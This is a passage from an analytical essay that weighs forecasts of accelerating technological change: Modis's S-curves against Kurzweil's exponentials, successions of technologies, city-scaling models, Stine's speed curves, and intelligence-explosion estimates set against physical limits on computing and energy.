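change = constant / time until the next milestone.

Modern physics, electricity, the car and the aeroplane form one milestone, dated 1900, and nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor form the next, dated 1950. The first was followed by a wait of 50 years and the second by a wait of 45, so Modis assigns them changes of 1/50 and 1/45 in "arbitrary units". The measure is just the reciprocal of the waiting time, so it contains no information about what electricity or the transistor did.

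He plotted these values against the number of the milestone, first to twenty-eighth, because no simple curve in ordinary time could cover 15 billion years with so many events crowded at the end. He fitted an exponential to the points and also the bell-shaped curve that describes growth per step along an S-curve. The two fits imply very different dates for the next five milestones:

| Milestone | S-curve fit | Exponential fit |
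|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

In the exponential fit, each wait between milestones is 47% as long as the one before. As with Yudkowsky's doublings, the waits add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would arrive by a fixed date. According to Modis, the fit puts milestones six days apart by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later.

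This curve is exponential only when change is plotted against the number of milestones. In calendar time it is hyperbolic, with total change following the φ = 2 equation. Modis treats the curve's failure as a failure of the exponential trend that singularity theorists believe in. But Kurzweil predicts exponential or double exponential growth and places his singularity around 2045. The absence of a milestone in 2009 or 2015 refutes one particular hyperbola and is only weak evidence against slower forms of acceleration.

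The support for the S-curve is also thin. The exponential and the S-curve fit the data about equally well apart from the most recent value, and Modis admits that the quality of the fit is a weak argument. From the fall of Rome onwards, the waits between his milestones are 901, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. Each wait is about 40% of the one before, except the last, which is 90%. If the pattern had held, the next milestone after 1950 would have come around 1970. Listing the moon landing or the microprocessor as a separate milestone could therefore have removed the bend.

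Modis himself raises a more basic doubt. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. Recent events seem more important than distant ones, and he concedes that this alone would be enough to explain why milestones crowd together near the present. There may have been no acceleration, in which case the S-curve fit is as worthless as the exponential one, since both describe the same crowding.

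Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object to the choice of a logistic curve. A logistic suits something with a built-in maximum, like the percentage of people who use the internet. (Even there, Modis's estimate of 72% for the United States was too low; the figure is now around 92%.) They argue that using one to model the whole of history assumes what the model is meant to explain. An S-curve has a ceiling whatever numbers it is fitted to.

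A hyperbola need not imply a takeoff either. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that a hyperbolic curve with a singularity near 2027 describes the growth of complexity on Earth over billions of years with surprising accuracy. But he sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude around that date, and interprets it as an inflection point after which the pace of change declines. He agrees with Modis about the future, although Modis rejects hyperbolic curves.

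### The milestone of 2023

Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that three milestones on the exponential schedule were overdue by 2020. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), an analysis first published in 2022, he counted five. Nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy had appeared for 25 years, so he kept his forecast of milestones in 2033 and 2078. He suggested that the first might be a cluster of achievements in fields such as AI, robotics and bioengineering.

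Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, ranks the emergence of AI in 2023 with the internet and the printing press as a milestone. It came 28 years after the previous milestone in 1995, and ten years earlier than he had forecast. His S-curve had predicted a gap of 38 years and his exponential 14, so the S-curve was closer, but neither was accurate.

Modis repeated the analysis with 14 milestones in human history, starting from the domestication of fire. The underlying list has 128 entries, 25 of which ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked. The new fit places the next milestone around 2050 to 2052 and still puts humanity at the top of the curve, about to enter a decline.

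The earlier analysis, however, put the peak of change in the mid-1990s, at the internet, while the new one puts it around 2016, three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI. Modis considers the two results largely compatible. But a peak that moves about twenty years later when one new milestone is added is hard to distinguish from a curve that is still rising.

Modis also responds to his own earlier doubt about perception. He argues that the very greatest milestones should keep their importance, and that the forecasts depend mainly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any. This addresses the danger of missing old milestones, but people could still overrate new ones, and the refitted curve depends heavily on an event that was about two years old when he published.

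### Vinge and Kurzweil reply

Vinge wrote a short, friendly response to Modis's chapter, one of two printed after it in the 2012 volume. He defined the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, and said the critical question was how much computing power and software this takes and whether progress will get that far. On this definition, Modis could be right about every S-curve and still be wrong about the singularity, because progress could level off after reaching superhuman intelligence. The shape of the curve doesn't determine whether its ceiling is that high.

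Kurzweil complained that Modis had attacked a thesis he didn't hold, that every exponential goes on forever, using a point about S-curves that was already in Kurzweil's book. He argued that the slowdowns in gross domestic product, car accidents, AIDS cases and nuclear power were irrelevant because these are not information technologies. He said the number of internet users obviously has to level off because the number of people is limited. He thought the right measure was calculations per second per constant dollar, which had risen for well over a century and showed no slowdown.

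He also rejected Modis's claim that believers in the singularity measure intelligence by speed of calculation. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of roughly 43,000.

Kurzweil has the stronger argument about the examples. A limit on how many people can go online, or on how many deaths drivers will tolerate, implies nothing about how cheap computing can become. But his defence makes his thesis harder to test. When growth in transistor counts slows, he can say that they belong to a single paradigm, his word for one method of building computers, and switch to a broader measure that is still rising.

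He accepted that shrinking transistors, like vacuum tubes before them, would follow an S-curve to its end. He expected three-dimensional chips to take over and keep the overall trend exponential. Modis replies that the overall trend is an S-curve too.

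## The argument that one S-curve follows another without end

An envelope curve is the overall trend across a succession of technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. Kurzweil's forecast depends on the envelope, so he can accept most of what Modis says about individual technologies. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and another method of computing to replace it.

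He counts five methods so far: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 American census, the relay machines of the Second World War, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller. The transistor was a different device, and its limits were much further off.

Kurzweil answers the objection that growth uses up whatever feeds it by arguing that innovation draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources. One is the tools from the previous stage, such as the computers engineers use to design the next computers. The other is the variety of things to try, which human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying. He doesn't expect computation to come near its physical limits this century.

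### The arithmetic of succession

Suppose the first technology can reach a level of 10, the second 100 and the third 1,000, and a new one arrives every ten years. The best available level then rises tenfold per decade, or about 26% a year. The envelope of these S-curves is exponential, although no single technology grows exponentially for long.

Viewed up close, this path rises in steps. Each new technology overtakes the old one when it reaches a tenth of its own ceiling, while its growth is still nearly exponential. If r in the logistic equation is 1 a year, the new technology then takes 4.4 years to get from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and hardly improves for the rest of the decade. The steep years look like a takeoff and the flat years like saturation, though the envelope has the same slope throughout.

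The outcome changes if the gaps between technologies shrink, and it matters a great deal how they shrink. The table counts the technologies that have arrived by each date, including the first one at the start. (The middle row treats arrivals as a smooth flow, so its figures are approximate.)

| Gap between technologies | 10 years | 19 years | 20 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years throughout | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
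| Halves every decade | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1,500 |
| Halves with each new technology | 2 | 5 | infinitely many | – |

In the bottom row, the gaps are 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on, which add up to 20 years. The eleventh technology arrives a week before the end of those 20 years, and the twentieth 20 minutes before. The envelope does reach infinity, but only if people invent, build and install infinitely many technologies in that time.

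Even infinitely many technologies might not produce unlimited growth. If the first multiplies the starting level by 10, the second by the square root of 10, the third by the fourth root of 10 and so on, all of them together multiply it by only 100.

Kurzweil's claim that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade corresponds to the middle row. In that case, the number of technologies grows exponentially. If each brings a tenfold gain, the level grows double exponentially but is finite on every date. His version still requires about 1,500 technologies in a century, but his own list for computing has five in about a hundred years.

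### Cities that have to keep innovating

*Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) arrives at a similar requirement from data on cities. It compares cities of different sizes within the same country and finds that many quantities are proportional to population raised to a power, β. A city with twice the population has about 1.8 times the road surface (β = 0.83, from German data), but 2.2 times the total wages and 2.4 times the new patents (β = 1.12 and 1.27, from American data).

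They then assumed that a city produces resources Y₀N^β, where N is its population. Keeping one person costs R a year and adding one costs E. If the city spends on growth whatever is left after upkeep, then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N.

Population follows an S-curve when β is below one, as it is for infrastructure. When β is above one, as it is for wages and inventions, a city that starts with a surplus reaches an infinite population at a finite date, so β has the same role as the feedback exponent φ.

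Resources run out before growth becomes infinite, and in the model the city stagnates and collapses. A major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants in the equation, which starts a new cycle and postpones the date at which growth would become infinite. But the time available in each cycle is proportional to N^(1−β), so a larger city has less time to find its next innovation. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that a city of one million people has roughly 50 years.

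With β = 1.1, the same formula allows a cycle of at most 40 years for a city of ten million and 32 years for a city of a hundred million. If every cycle multiplies the population tenfold and lasts as long as the formula allows, the cycles add up to about 243 years. Endless growth would therefore require infinitely many innovations in less than 250 years. Geoffrey West, one of the model's creators, names iron, the Industrial Revolution and computers as past resets in the Centre for Liveable Cities' *growth innovation economies of scale and the pace of life*. He says the catch is that "the time between those innovations gets shorter".

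There is less evidence for the cycles than for the exponents. Growth rates in New York City show successively shorter bursts of faster-than-exponential growth, and β = 1.09 fits their timing well, but this is only one city. The exponents come from comparing different cities at one date, which doesn't establish how a single city changes as it grows. Bettencourt and colleagues cite Kurzweil's book for waves of technological change, so their model isn't independent support for him. The model also gives only the rate at which a growing city requires innovations, and includes no mechanism that produces them.

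### Modis on shorter product lives

Modis also expects technologies to follow one another, but he thinks the succession eventually ends. In his scheme, small S-curves make up a larger one. Those near the middle of the larger curve last longest and contribute most, while those near its beginning and end are short and contribute little. He therefore treats shrinking product lives as a sign of saturation. In his example, a labourer who loads boxes for a computer manufacturer notices that the names on them change three times as often as they used to. According to Modis's table, the labourer can deduce that the technology behind the products is about 87% exhausted.

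Kurzweil takes the same observation as a sign of acceleration. Modis's table can't show which of them is right, because it is symmetrical. Product lives are 30% of the longest at both 13% and 87% of the ceiling. The labourer has to assume that product lives have already passed their peak on a curve with a ceiling, but Kurzweil disputes that there is a ceiling.

A better test is how much each new technology adds. Late steps on Modis's larger curve are short and also add little. In the succession with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, each step adds more than all the earlier ones combined, however short the gaps become.

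Modis's two historical examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four waves over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves. Both had a ceiling from the start, because the number of stable elements and the area of Italy are limited. He also applied the table to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had been the newest version for longer than any other, and its next two successors were on course to hold that position for 57% and 53% as long. He concluded that Windows would be between 69% and 80% exhausted by 2012, and expected its growth to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 was the newest version from 2015 to 2021, longer than XP had been, and that doesn't fit a curve past its midpoint.

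Modis allows that a new sequence of S-curves in microchips and operating systems may begin around 2030. If large S-curves can also follow one another, they form a larger envelope, and the same disagreement arises over whether that envelope eventually levels off.

### Moore's law since 2001

Kurzweil and Modis both made forecasts about computing that one can now check.

In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that chipmakers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months, and that the circuits also ran twice as fast because electrons had less far to travel. His claim about speed was fair at the time. Intel's desktop processors went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. Heat then ended the doubling. Engineers had kept chips cool by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, but they couldn't lower it much further without the transistors leaking current.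 Two decades later, the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz, compared with the nearly 4,000 they would have reached if the doubling had continued.

Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on a chip, and graphics chips had thousands of small processors working at once. This is the succession Kurzweil describes, but the replacement was only partial, because parallel hardware speeds up only the work that programmers can divide into parts that can run at the same time.

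Modis fitted an S-curve to the number of transistors in Intel's microprocessors, with a ceiling at most eight times the level of about 2012. He thought Intel's Poulson chip, which has 3.1 billion transistors, was evidence for the S-curve over an exponential. Apple's M3 Max, released in 2023, has 92 billion, about 30 times as many. Poulson was not the largest chip of its day, but the ceiling was clearly too low.

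Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing power per dollar would keep growing exponentially, but he was wrong that the growth rate would also rise exponentially. He predicted that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from late 2022, cost about $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second at standard precision and 7 × 10¹⁴ at the low precision common in AI, so it falls short by a factor of 30 to 240. Measured from the level Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000, computing power per dollar doubled every 15 to 18 months. He had said that the doubling time was already one year and would keep falling.

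Growth in the number of transistors that fit in a given area has slowed more clearly. The density of logic circuits grew by about 50% a year from 1998 to 2010 and has grown much more slowly since, according to DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, a Turkish report on a roadmap from the Belgian research institute imec.

The plans of TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips for Apple and Nvidia, show how much the growth in chip density has slowed. Engadget's *TSMC shows off 1.4nm chip tech that will appear in future iPhones* (2025) reports that A14, a manufacturing process due in 2028, will fit 20% more logic into the same area than the 2-nanometre process before it. DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı* (2026) puts the gain at 23%, with another 6% from A13 in 2029. The gains in the second report add up to about 30% in four years, and at that rate density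 would take about a decade to double.

Chipmakers are gradually moving into the third dimension, which Kurzweil named as the sixth paradigm. They already stack finished chips on top of one another. The next step on imec's roadmap is the CFET, which stacks the two kinds of transistor in a logic circuit. DonanımHaber dates it to 2034, with the "0.7-nanometre" generation, and expects "0.3-nanometre" chips in 2040. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) puts the "0.3-nanometre" chips in 2038. These names are labels for generations and no longer describe the size of anything on the chip. Finer wiring alone would raise density about 3.2-fold, and stacking and better design could bring the total to 10 or 12 times. Even if all of this arrives by 2040, density will have grown by less than 20% a year.

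For one S-curve to follow another, manufacturers also have to be willing to pay for the next technology, and some may be willing when others are not. Clubic's *TSMC moins en verve ?* (2026) reports that TSMC is for now doing without the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which cost about $400 million each, and will get what it can from the machines it already has. Intel, however, has installed them.

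### Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed

In a May 1961 article, G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, accused his fellow writers of being too conservative. The excerpt *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine 1961, reposted in 2011) describes the combined curve, or envelope, of transport speeds. A person walks at 4 miles an hour and a horse gallops at 30. Trains went from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905, and aeroplanes went from 30 in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in 1952. The speed of each kind of vehicle levelled off, and a vehicle based on a new concept took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. It bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth was faster than exponential.

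The method had already produced an impressive prediction. According to Stine, officers at the US Air Force's research office drew the curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, when Sputnik did. Stine extended the curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He worried that this might be too cautious. He admitted that he had no idea how it would happen, but inferred that a major breakthrough must be coming. Another of his curves indicated that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the sun puts out.

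An online review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* uses aircraft as a counterexample to accelerating returns. The speed record for crewed aircraft dates from 1976, and the fastest military and passenger aircraft, the Blackbird spy plane and Concorde, have both retired. In spaceflight, no crew has gone much faster than Apollo 10's, which reached about 24,800 miles an hour on its way back from the Moon in 1969.

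An ordinary exponential forecast would also have failed. Between the Wright brothers' flight at 30 miles an hour and Apollo 10, the top speed of human travel doubled about every seven years. At that pace, people would now be travelling at about eight million miles an hour.

In *STINE*, a post containing a passage from his book *The Spike*, the science writer Damien Broderick (1997) gives two reasons for the failure. First, no vehicle can reach the speed of light. A 100-ton ship at 99.99% of that speed would carry the energy of about 150 million megatons of TNT (Broderick gives 220 million). Second, Stine's curves merely linked "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories".

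The second reason would also rule out Kurzweil's curve, which links devices as different as census machines and microchips, and the Air Force's version of Stine's curve, which was right about 1957. The speed of light doesn't explain the failure either, since crewed flight never came near it. Stine's curve failed because nothing replaced the chemical rocket. Raising a rocket's final speed by an amount equal to its exhaust speed multiplies the starting mass it needs by about 2.7, so equal gains in speed require exponentially more fuel. Few customers had a reason to pay for that, and nobody found a cheaper engine.

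Stine used the same method on computers. He guessed that the brain has four billion circuits and thought a digital computer might have as many by 1970. Single chips passed four billion transistors around 2012, so this forecast was about 40 years early. His forecast about speed looks no closer to coming true than when he made it. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, thought Stine might be "more right than wrong" in overall outline, despite his dates. Broderick wrote in an earlier post that when he asked Stine about his predictions, Stine replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative".

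### Whether successors run out

The disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis comes down to whether the supply of new technologies has a limit.

One reason to think that S-curves could follow one another without end is that inventors make new technologies by combining old ones. Ten technologies can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs leads to something new each year, growth is proportional to the square of the number of technologies, and that number becomes infinite at a finite date. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) tested this idea with models in which technologies also age. They found that a singularity can appear when old inventions stay available for new combinations, but only under some conditions. Ageing matters because if inventors use only the latest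 hundred technologies, they always have 4,950 pairs to try, and new technologies arrive at a steady rate. The share of useful pairs could also fall as inventors use up the good ones.

Kurzweil lists four handovers in computing, and all four succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate an unknown chance from a run of successes, gives a probability of five in six that a fifth handover succeeds. By the same rule, the chance that the next ten all succeed is one in three, and the chance that the series never ends is zero. These figures probably overstate computing's chances, because Kurzweil chose an example in which the handovers had worked. An analyst in 1961 could have made much the same argument about transport. But Kurzweil doesn't need an endless series. Six more tenfold steps would multiply computing power by a million, and the rule gives a chance of almost one half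 that all six succeed.

If the supply of successors is running low, each one should add a smaller factor than the last, arrive after a longer flat stretch, or take more effort to develop. Evidence of falling research productivity suggests that the effort is already rising, and TSMC's next processes add smaller factors than earlier ones did. If the supply is plentiful, rivals should be improving faster than the established technology before it stalls. Kurzweil's candidates in 2001 included nanotubes and optical, DNA and quantum computing, and none of these has displaced silicon in general-purpose computers. This is only weak evidence against a plentiful supply, because silicon is still improving, which makes it harder to displace.

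None of these signs is available before a technology has begun to slow. Similarly, when a model describes AI progress as two successive S-curves, data from those curves can't show whether there will be a third. Even where physics sets a final limit, a succession of S-curves can stall long before reaching it. For example, the speed of light is about 27,000 times the speed of Apollo 10.

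## The argument that the ceiling is finite but very far away

Technology can stall far below a physical limit, but it can also advance a very long way before reaching one. A third group of writers therefore accepts that growth must level off but does not find this reassuring. They argue that progress can overwhelm people without becoming infinitely fast, if the ceiling is far above anything people can cope with and technology reaches it before anyone can react.

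*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of this argument. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". This requires a large gain in intelligence, but not an infinite one. Part of that gain could be speed, since Good guessed that computers would probably send pulses about a million times faster than a brain (*All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, organism.earth).

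*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses the same factor of a million to describe "weak superhumanity", a mind that is merely faster than ours. At that speed, a year of thought takes 32 seconds. Vinge argued that a prisoner who thought this much faster than the guards would eventually think of advice for them that also happened to set the prisoner free. He expected more from minds that were better as well as faster, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight.

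### A ceiling of one million

Suppose a measure of AI capability starts at 1, doubles every four months at first, and follows an S-curve with a ceiling of one million. The ceiling is about 20 doublings above the starting point. In the logistic equation, the growth rate r is ln 2 divided by a third of a year, or 2.08 per year, and the curve reaches half its ceiling after ln(999,999)/r = 6.6 years.

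| Year | S-curve | Exponential | S-curve's growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8.0-fold |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 8.0-fold |
| 4 | 4,079 | 4,096 | 8.0-fold |
| 5 | 31,700 | 32,800 | 7.8-fold |
| 6 | 208,000 | 262,000 | 6.5-fold |
| 7 | 677,000 | 2,100,000 | 3.3-fold |
| 8 | 944,000 | 16,800,000 | 1.4-fold |

After four years the two curves differ by less than half a percent, and after five by 3%, which is too little to notice in most data. After six years the gap is obvious, at 26%, but by then the midpoint is less than eight months away. A sceptic who said in the first year that this was an S-curve would have been right, but capability would have risen about 200,000-fold before the data clearly showed it.

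The height of the ceiling has little effect on the timing. Raising it from a million to a billion times the present level delays the midpoint by 3.3 years. If the ceiling were only 14 times the present level, which is Modis's maximum, the midpoint would come after about 15 months. At this pace, a millionfold ceiling allows about five more years of growth than a 14-fold one, but the final level is 70,000 times as high.

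However, a distant ceiling does not make growth accelerate. In the example, growth starts at eightfold a year and never exceeds that rate. A takeoff with shrinking doubling times also needs a feedback exponent above one. With an exponent of two, dX/dt = gX²(1 − X/K), and if the ceiling and the four-month first doubling stay the same, X reaches the midpoint after eight months instead of 6.6 years.

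### A finite number of steps

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) took Yudkowsky's doublings of speed and supposed that each new generation of machines was also 10% more intelligent than the last. Speed and intelligence would then both pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers granted that the laws of physics forbid this, but thought both might still reach the limits of what is physically possible. He considered it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

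In this example, a limit on speed would add little time. Chalmers suggests that superintelligence could be defined as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100, which takes 49 generations at 10% a generation. If speed stops rising after 20 generations, at about a million times the starting level, those 20 take four years less two minutes. Each later generation needs two years of thinking at the original speed, which takes about one minute at the new speed, so the remaining 29 take half an hour. If speed stops rising at a thousand times the starting level, the remaining generations take about four weeks in total.

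Slow factories make far more difference. If building each generation takes three months of calendar time, as in the earlier objection to Yudkowsky's series, all 49 take about 16 years.

These sums depend on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He doubted that it holds all the way to infinity but noted that the argument needs it only over a limited range, such as 100 steps. It might still fail early. In his example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if such gains continued forever, they would compound to only 21%, which would put the ceiling just above human level.

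*The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, raises the possibility that the process of minds building smarter minds never starts. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but can't make a mind smarter than its own. The post distinguishes minds that can imagine another intelligence, minds that can copy their own level of intelligence, and minds that can build a mind smart enough to build a still smarter one. Nobody has shown that human minds are of the last kind, though people assume they are.

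Vinge described what a low ceiling would look like. If engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, its performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful machines, but none that "woke up", and would probably remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress. Clock speeds did level off at about that time, but because of heat rather than design complexity.

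### What a million-fold gain could mean

Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, usually measures headroom in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing for the same result counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold rise in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In their illustration, 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed become 30 million superintelligent AIs that think at 120 times human speed. Counting only hours of thought, this is a rise from the equivalent of 900,000 people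 to 3.6 billion, compared with roughly ten million human researchers in the world.

Much smaller gains could come too fast for institutions to handle. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of the century after 1925 packed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a much riskier course.

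Technology can speed up while people still need the same time to think, talk and learn. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen on earlier dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven speedup to living through the century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. For decisions like Kennedy's, a tenfold acceleration is therefore enough to bring progress close to an effectively infinite rate.

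They calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment that more thinking can't replace. In their cautious scenario, AI has already caught up with human researchers, training runs have stopped growing, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still grows ten million-fold in a decade. (Their text elsewhere gives ten billion for what seems to be the same case, but the lower figure is already a thousand times what they need.)

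The allowance for experiments is the weakest number in this calculation. If a drug trial takes five years because researchers have to observe patients for five years, more thinking won't shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress doesn't have to wait for the slowest field, and that mathematics, software and simulation could advance enormously by themselves. That is plausible, but a century of progress in those fields alone would change the world less than the century they describe, which included penicillin and jet aircraft.

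### Physical limits on computing

Some limits on computing follow directly from physics. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the best known in 1961. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces both into one. This lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Since total entropy cannot fall, the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and at temperature T that means absorbing heat of at least

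E = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts, which is 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. At Landauer's limit, that energy would erase about 150 million bits. But an ordinary chip erases many bits in each operation. If it has to erase 1,000, its efficiency can improve only about 150,000-fold.

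There are ways around this limit. Near the temperature of deep space, about 3 kelvin, the minimum energy is 100 times lower. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, can avoid erasing most bits. But nobody has yet built one that competes with ordinary chips.

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd derived a speed limit that applies to any computer, reversible or not. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that rate, a one-kilogram computer would have to turn its whole mass into energy and use all of that energy for computing. It would be hotter than the core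 of the sun and contain as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb.

The amount of information a computer can store also has a limit, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram and one metre, Sandberg puts this at around 10⁴³ bits. The bound comes from the physics of black holes. Bekenstein argued that if an object held more than this, dropping it into a black hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe. A black hole itself holds exactly the maximum.

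The next table converts the distances into doublings, based on rough assumptions that the B200 weighs a kilogram and that a kilogram of the best flash drives holds about 10¹⁶ bits. A tenfold error in either figure would change the result by only about three doublings.

| Limit | Possible gain | Doublings | Years, doubling every two years | Years, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
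| Landauer, 1,000 erased bits per operation | 150,000 | 17 | 34 | 6 |
| Landauer, one erased bit per operation | 150 million | 27 | 54 | 9 |
| Bekenstein, storage | 3 × 10²⁷ | 91 | 182 | 30 |
| Lloyd, speed | 2 × 10³⁵ | 118 | 236 | 39 |

The possible gain in the last row is about 10³⁰ times that in the first, yet with a doubling every four months, it takes only 33 years longer to use up. This supports both sides, because physical limits leave ample room for change that people would find overwhelming, but also mean that growth at this pace ends within a human lifetime.

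### How far the nearer limits are

The limits that matter are nearer than Lloyd's computer, which nobody expects engineers to build. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much each part of AI development could add to effective compute before it reaches what they call effective physical limits.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Doublings |
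|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ | 43 |
| Chip technology | 10⁶ | 20 |
| Making more chips on Earth | 10⁵ | 17 |
| Using all the sun's energy from space | 10⁹ | 30 |

The last figure is easy to check, because the sun puts out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. The figure for chip technology is the million-fold gain from the worked example. It falls between the two Landauer figures, so it breaks no physical law, but engineers don't know how to achieve most of it. On the imec roadmap described earlier, density increases 10- to 12-fold by about 2040. Unless other improvements to ordinary chips are very large, much of the remaining factor of about 100,000 would have to come from technologies that no manufacturer has yet scheduled.

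Software has the most room to improve, but the estimate of how much is also the least certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, on some measures, language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. If so, matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the computation needed for training by five orders of magnitude. Any further gain depends on how far the brain is from the optimum, and no law of physics determines that in a simple way.

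Davidson and Houlden estimate that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of gains will remain once AI has taken over AI research. Effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. Under these and their other assumptions, they find a 60% chance that at least three years of progress happen in a single year, and a 20% chance that at least ten do. To estimate how far improvements could go beyond the brain's level, they asked various people to guess and had others review the answers. In a reply to a reader, one of the two called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty is far greater than the model's range.

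The physical limits are therefore well established but too remote to affect the next few decades. The software limits could matter soon, but estimates of them are mostly guesswork. The low end of the range would still allow a million-fold gain, but the derivations from physics can't correct the error if the guesses about software are badly wrong.

Some ceilings are much closer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they run into limits on power and other resources, probably within a decade. That is only about 13 doublings, and shortages of data or chips could also limit this growth.

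### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Limits on energy are closer than limits on computing if all activity stays on Earth. In 2011, Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated how close the energy limits are if energy use grows by 2.3% a year, a rate he chose because it means a tenfold increase every century.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and has an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If people release an additional P watts, and the atmosphere stays as it is, the temperature becomes roughly

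T = 288 × (1 + P/(1.2 × 10¹⁷))^(1/4).

The Earth's surface would reach 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, if P were 2.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is about 11,000 times present energy use, which is about 20 trillion watts. At Murphy's growth rate, energy use would reach that level in about 400 years. Fusion would not help, because it also releases heat. Solar panels don't add heat in the same way, but after 400 years people would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

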